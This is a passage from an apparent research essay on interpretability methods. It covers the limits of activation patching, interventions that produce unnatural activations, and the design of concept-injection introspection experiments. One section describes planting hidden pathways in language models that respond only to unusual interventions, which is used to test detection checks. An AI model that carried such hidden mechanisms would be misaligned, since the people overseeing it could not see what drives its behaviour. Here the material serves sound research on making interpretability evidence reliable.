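Restoring a component and breaking it test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two others. If C needs both, breaking either one stops it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does nothing. If C needs only one of them, no matter which, restoring either is enough, but breaking only one has no effect. A patch that restores a report therefore shows only that the component *can* support the report in that run, not that the model normally relies on it.

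Some networks also contain backup components, which take over a task when researchers disable the component that usually does it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. If a component normally raises a logit by 1, removing it would then lower the logit by only 0.3, and the component would look much less important than it is.

Patching one component at a time can miss interactions as well. Suppose A and B are normally 0, a patch sets either of them to 1, and two possible mechanisms produce the score y:

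y = 2A + 3B

y = 2A + 3B + 5AB

Patching A alone gives 2 under both mechanisms, and patching B alone gives 3. The results differ only when an experimenter patches both, which gives 5 under one mechanism and 10 under the other. Gemma's detection of its own errors is a real example, since at some layers ablating the newline impaired detection only when the last token of the answer was also ablated.

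Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much activation patching can miss. They considered components linked by linear functions, and candidate mechanisms that were polynomials up to degree three. With two components, patching one at a time could not test 30 percent of the dimensions along which such mechanisms can differ, and with five components this rose to 71.4 percent. In 185 runs on three language models, patching one component at a time always detected some of the interaction they looked for, but often only weakly. In 171 of those runs, the mean square of the interaction was more than ten times larger when they patched two components together.

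A method can have a large blind spot without missing a large effect. Kadu and colleagues also tested a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences like "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. Changing an earlier attention head altered the effect of a later one by a median of only 2.62 percent. They describe this result as exploratory, but it suggests that single patches can be reliable in some circuits and that researchers can check whether they are.

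### Activations that no text would produce

An intervention can also succeed through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods push activations outside their natural range. They illustrate this problem with a tiny network that adds up the outputs of three units and answers A if the total is above zero. Ordinary A inputs activate one of the first two units but not the third, and ordinary B inputs activate none of the three.

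They then add the average difference between A and B inputs to each B input. The network now answers A in both test cases, as intended. But in one case the only active unit is the third, which no ordinary input activates, so the result doesn't show how the network normally reaches that answer.

Researchers often guard against this by checking that the altered activations stay close to natural ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such checks by planting hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt and responded only when an intervention pushed later activations to unusual values. They then ran 1.4 million interventions, such as making a model continue a sentence about a king with "she". On this pronoun task, two standard measures of distance were worse than guessing at identifying which successful interventions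 depended on a planted pathway, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46. Those interventions tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the genuine successes did.

This makes the check by Kumaran and colleagues less reassuring. They found that their altered activations stayed within or near the normal range, but their measure, though different, also examines only the activations at the altered position. A change that looks small there could still have unusual effects in later layers. Liu and Chen propose holding later neurons within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, to see whether the effect survives. This test worked well when a planted pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but less reliably when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

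Outside these planted cases, the problem may be rare. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one method on a grammar task. That method searches for a direction that produces the desired answer, and Liu and Chen had prevented it from using the direction the model actually uses. Plain patching therefore seems less prone to this problem than methods that search for an effect.

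Concept injection raises a different problem, because the added vector may be several times as long as the original activation and so produce an unnatural state. The experiment can still test whether a model detects such states, but a positive result does not establish that the model can also observe its ordinary ones.

### When the protection runs out

As the *constellations* reply showed, the timing argument supports a claim only if the claim comes before any clue to it in the reply. When Lindsey injected *secrecy*, Claude Opus 4.1 described a possible injected thought as "perhaps related to concealment, hiddenness, or privacy". Only "concealment" came before any clue, since that word was itself a clue to the other two.

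An experimenter can measure how much a later claim depends on the text already written by giving the same partial reply to a clean model, one without the injection. Suppose the injected model continues with "hiddenness" 25 percent of the time. If the clean model does so 20 percent of the time, the text explains most of that rate. If the clean model almost never does, something internal is still contributing.

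Words that look harmless can also be clues. Suppose an opening word is 1.2 times as likely in runs with an injection as in runs without one. If half the runs have an injection, seeing the word raises the probability of an injection from 50 to about 55 percent. Ten such clues, if independent, would multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and raise the probability to 86 percent. A model could use these clues only if it had learned how injections change its writing, and it may not have. Still, only the first token is completely free of them, because the model has written nothing before it.

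For models that reason in writing before they answer, the first token means the first token of the reasoning. If a model writes a thousand tokens of hidden reasoning before it opens its visible answer with "Yes", it could already have read that reasoning. If the experimenters write all the text themselves, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, the model can't learn about its state from the text at any point, because no token depends on that state.

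The table shows which rival explanations each of the main designs excludes. "Yes" means the design excludes the explanation. A "private cue" is any internal evidence from which the model might infer its state, such as an unspoken word.

| Design | Reading its own output | Working it out from the text | Vector acting directly on the answer | General push towards one answer | Inference from a private cue |
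|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey's early "yes", with the vector still on | Yes, for the first token | Yes | No | Partly, through control questions | No |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' fixed text, with the vector off before the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through control questions | No |
| Asking which of ten sentences an experimenter altered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lindsey's prefilled word, with the vector on the sentence before it | Yes | Partly; the vector may change how the model understands the sentence | Yes | Yes; the concept has to match the word | No |
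| Predicting labels computed from the model's activations | Yes | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | No |
| Kumaran and colleagues' swap of states just after the answer | Partly; the model may have judged the answer before the request | Partly; the question and answer stay in the prompt | Yes | Yes; ratings move both ways | No |
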